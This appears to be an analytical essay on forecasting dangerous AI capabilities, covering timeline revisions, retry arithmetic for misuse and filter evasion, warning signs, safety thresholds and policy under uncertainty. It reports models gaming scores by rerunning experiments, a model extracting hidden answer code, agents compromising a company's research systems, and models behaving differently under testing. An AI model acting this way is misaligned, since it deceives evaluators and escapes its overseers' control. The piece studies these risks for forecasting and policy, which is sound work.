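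The group's view changed quickly. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure it later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and publishing each revision lets others score them. But people surprised by an event they gave less than one chance in 25 should probably widen their ranges as well as move them. Instead, all the group's forecasters now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive within a single year, 2027.

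Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project could both be right about what they measured, since AI might speed up the routine parts of research without being able to invent a method. They disagree about what happens next. If inventing methods needs something that current models lack, the fast progress on routine work resembles Bar-Hillel's first steps in translation. If the training that improved routine work also improves invention, a list of remaining obstacles will make the milestone look further away than it is. Owen and Bye plan to repeat Epoch AI's test with newer models and newer unpublished techniques, which would help to distinguish these cases.

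Other forecasters have recently far underestimated the speed of progress on related skills. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to reach 33% on the hard section of a programming benchmark by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that the section had only 15 problems at the time and that GPT-5.2 had solved five, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

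### When one success is enough

Dangerous uses of AI may arrive while models are still unreliable. Self-driving cars took so long partly because they have to succeed nearly every time, but someone who wants to do harm may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

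This calculation leaves out most of what makes misuse difficult. The table keeps the average chance per attempt at 5% and changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 60 independent attempts | 95% |
| Only 10 attempts, because each is costly | 40% |
| Each failure has a 5% chance of getting the person caught | 51% |
| Each failure has a 20% chance of getting the person caught | 21% |
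| One target in ten is vulnerable, and attempts on it work half the time | 10% |

The last row shows what happens when attempts aren't independent. Attempts on most targets will always fail, so after the first few, trying the same target again adds almost nothing to the chance of success. A gap in a person's knowledge has the same effect, because someone who misunderstands a step will keep getting it wrong.

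The 5.2% in the laboratory trial is the chance that one person succeeds in eight weeks, trying as often as they like, so it can't go into the formula as the chance per attempt. Sixty such people working separately would have about a 96% chance of at least one success, but sixty people from the internet-only group would have a 98% chance. The number of people trying makes a large difference, but this arithmetic by itself gives no reason to worry about AI. The trial also supplied the laboratory, the materials and the time, which a person acting alone would have to obtain without attracting attention.

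Retrying matters most when people can repeat each step of a job separately. Suppose a job has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Someone who gets one try at each step will finish about once in 1,000 attempts, while someone who gets up to five tries at each step will finish 73% of the time. Retrying a step requires knowing that it failed. An attacker on a computer system can often tell within seconds, while a biology experiment may take weeks and fail without showing why. This is one reason to expect the reassurance drawn from driving to stop being justified sooner for cyberattacks than for biology.

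In AI research too, repeated attempts help only when somebody can check the results honestly. In Epoch AI's test, when the models could not find a better method, they reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good in each run, 60 runs give a 95% chance of at least one good-looking result.

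People trying to prevent misuse face the long-tail problem. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and someone tries 60 wordings of a request, the chance that at least one gets through is about 45%, assuming the attempts are independent. The company can lower this chance without a perfect filter by closing the account after a few suspicious requests, which makes further attempts harder. So a forecast of when misuse becomes practical should include how many attempts people can make before somebody stops them, as well as how well the model performs.

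### Waiting for a warning

In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence," Yudkowsky argued that there would be no clear sign that AI was about to become dangerous, though many people assume there would be. In his view, people who see smoke already know there may be a fire, but an alarm lets them know that everyone else knows too, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

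Yudkowsky relied on an experiment from the 1960s, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two people who were in on the experiment and ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers were in a similar position, each reassured by the calm of the others.

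Yudkowsky also argued that experts could not be relied on to notice in time. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, and the panel went quiet. The panelists had been sure that general AI was far away, but became much less sure when they had to name specific things AI could not do soon. He concluded that people who wait until it is respectable to worry about general AI will wait until it is too late.

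Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, replied in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky supposed, or that people usually need an alarm before they act. Societies respond to many dangers without one, because evidence builds up and some people speak out before others. She thought that events could work as partial alarms for AI, that people in groups could encourage one another to take a risk seriously, and that telling them no alarm will ever come might make them more passive.

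Events since then partly support each side. ChatGPT made it much easier to discuss the risks of AI in public. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* argues that this proved Yudkowsky wrong in at least one key respect, but that he was still right that experts had not reached a consensus. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with more restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. This was an alarm for one company, and it came only after an incident.

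There is still no agreement on how soon AI will automate its own research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Within about two months, Epoch AI had called AI far from automating its own research, and the AI Futures Project had forecast that it would do so in 2027. A government that waits for groups like these to agree may have to wait until the outcome is known.

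### Acting without a reliable date

If nobody can predict the arrival of a dangerous capability to within a few years, the median forecast alone is a poor basis for a plan. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that people will need it within three years and a 50% chance within ten. A government that looks only at the median could wait seven years before starting, but one that is unwilling to accept a 10% chance of being late has to start now. Forecasters should therefore give early and late dates as well as a median, and planners should choose among them based on how long the preparation takes and how bad it would be to finish late.

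A forecaster can also use a very wide range to avoid being wrong. A forecast of "between 2027 and 2060" gives nobody a reason to do one thing rather than another. Saying which observation would narrow the range helps, as Parry and colleagues did when they asked how forecasters would respond to different results from a new trial.

Companies have tried to avoid arguing about dates by making if-then commitments, which require a certain precaution if tests show that a model can do a certain thing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Fixing the threshold in advance makes it harder to decide, after a model passes it, that the test was never important.

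A threshold is only as reliable as the test used to apply it. The virology test would have triggered precautions in April 2025, but a trial that summer found no clear benefit to beginners from the same generation of models. Measurement is also getting harder, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned in November. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The same model could therefore have been above or below a company's limit on time horizons. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a model could hide a dangerous ability during testing or simply behave differently in real use.

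A company would have less of this freedom if it set the method of measurement along with the threshold. It could decide in advance how to score cheating, who does the scoring, and what happens if the result is unclear. It will sometimes have to change a bad threshold, but it can announce the change before testing the next model instead of afterwards.

For biology, the strongest case is for more trials of hands-on work. The 2025 trial changed forecasts that written tests had left unclear, but it was too small to measure a moderate effect. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and AI doubles that rate, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than three times as many as took part. A bigger trial takes longer, and the models tested in the 2025 trial were already out of date when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Regular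 trials, with the next group ready to start when a new model appears, would reduce the delay.

Hong and colleagues also cautioned against treating their result as the worst case. They tested beginners with four hours of training in how to use AI, and the gain might be much larger with more skilled users or newer models. A reassuring trial is therefore evidence about the people and models it tested. Governments could use it to decide how urgent a measure is, but they would be wrong to cancel a measure because one group of students did no better with AI.

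Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Precautions have downsides even when they work as intended. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power devoted to training experiments on that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by shifting computing power to other models. A rule aimed at one model can therefore slow that model's development without slowing the company much.

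Some precautions are worth taking whether dangerous capabilities arrive soon or much later. The experts in the earlier biology survey thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic would be 1.25%. They thought the risk would fall to 0.4% if companies also made their models' safeguards harder to get around and the law required firms that sell made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the minimum to count as large, that reduction would save about 850 lives a year on average. Both percentages are guesses, and the same experts had just misjudged the date of a milestone by more than five years. But screening orders would still be useful if the danger came late or from people who never used AI.

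The argument is weaker for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse, such as a general pause in AI development. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown because, if they are right, companies will be using AI to improve AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Somebody who doubts METR's 80%, or thinks that invention will remain the bottleneck, could accept their reasoning and still reject the policy. Waiting would give both sides better evidence, but if AI is speeding up its own development, it would also leave less time to respond. A government could prepare for a pause, such as by establishing the legal powers and the ability to check what companies are doing, without yet deciding whether to impose one.
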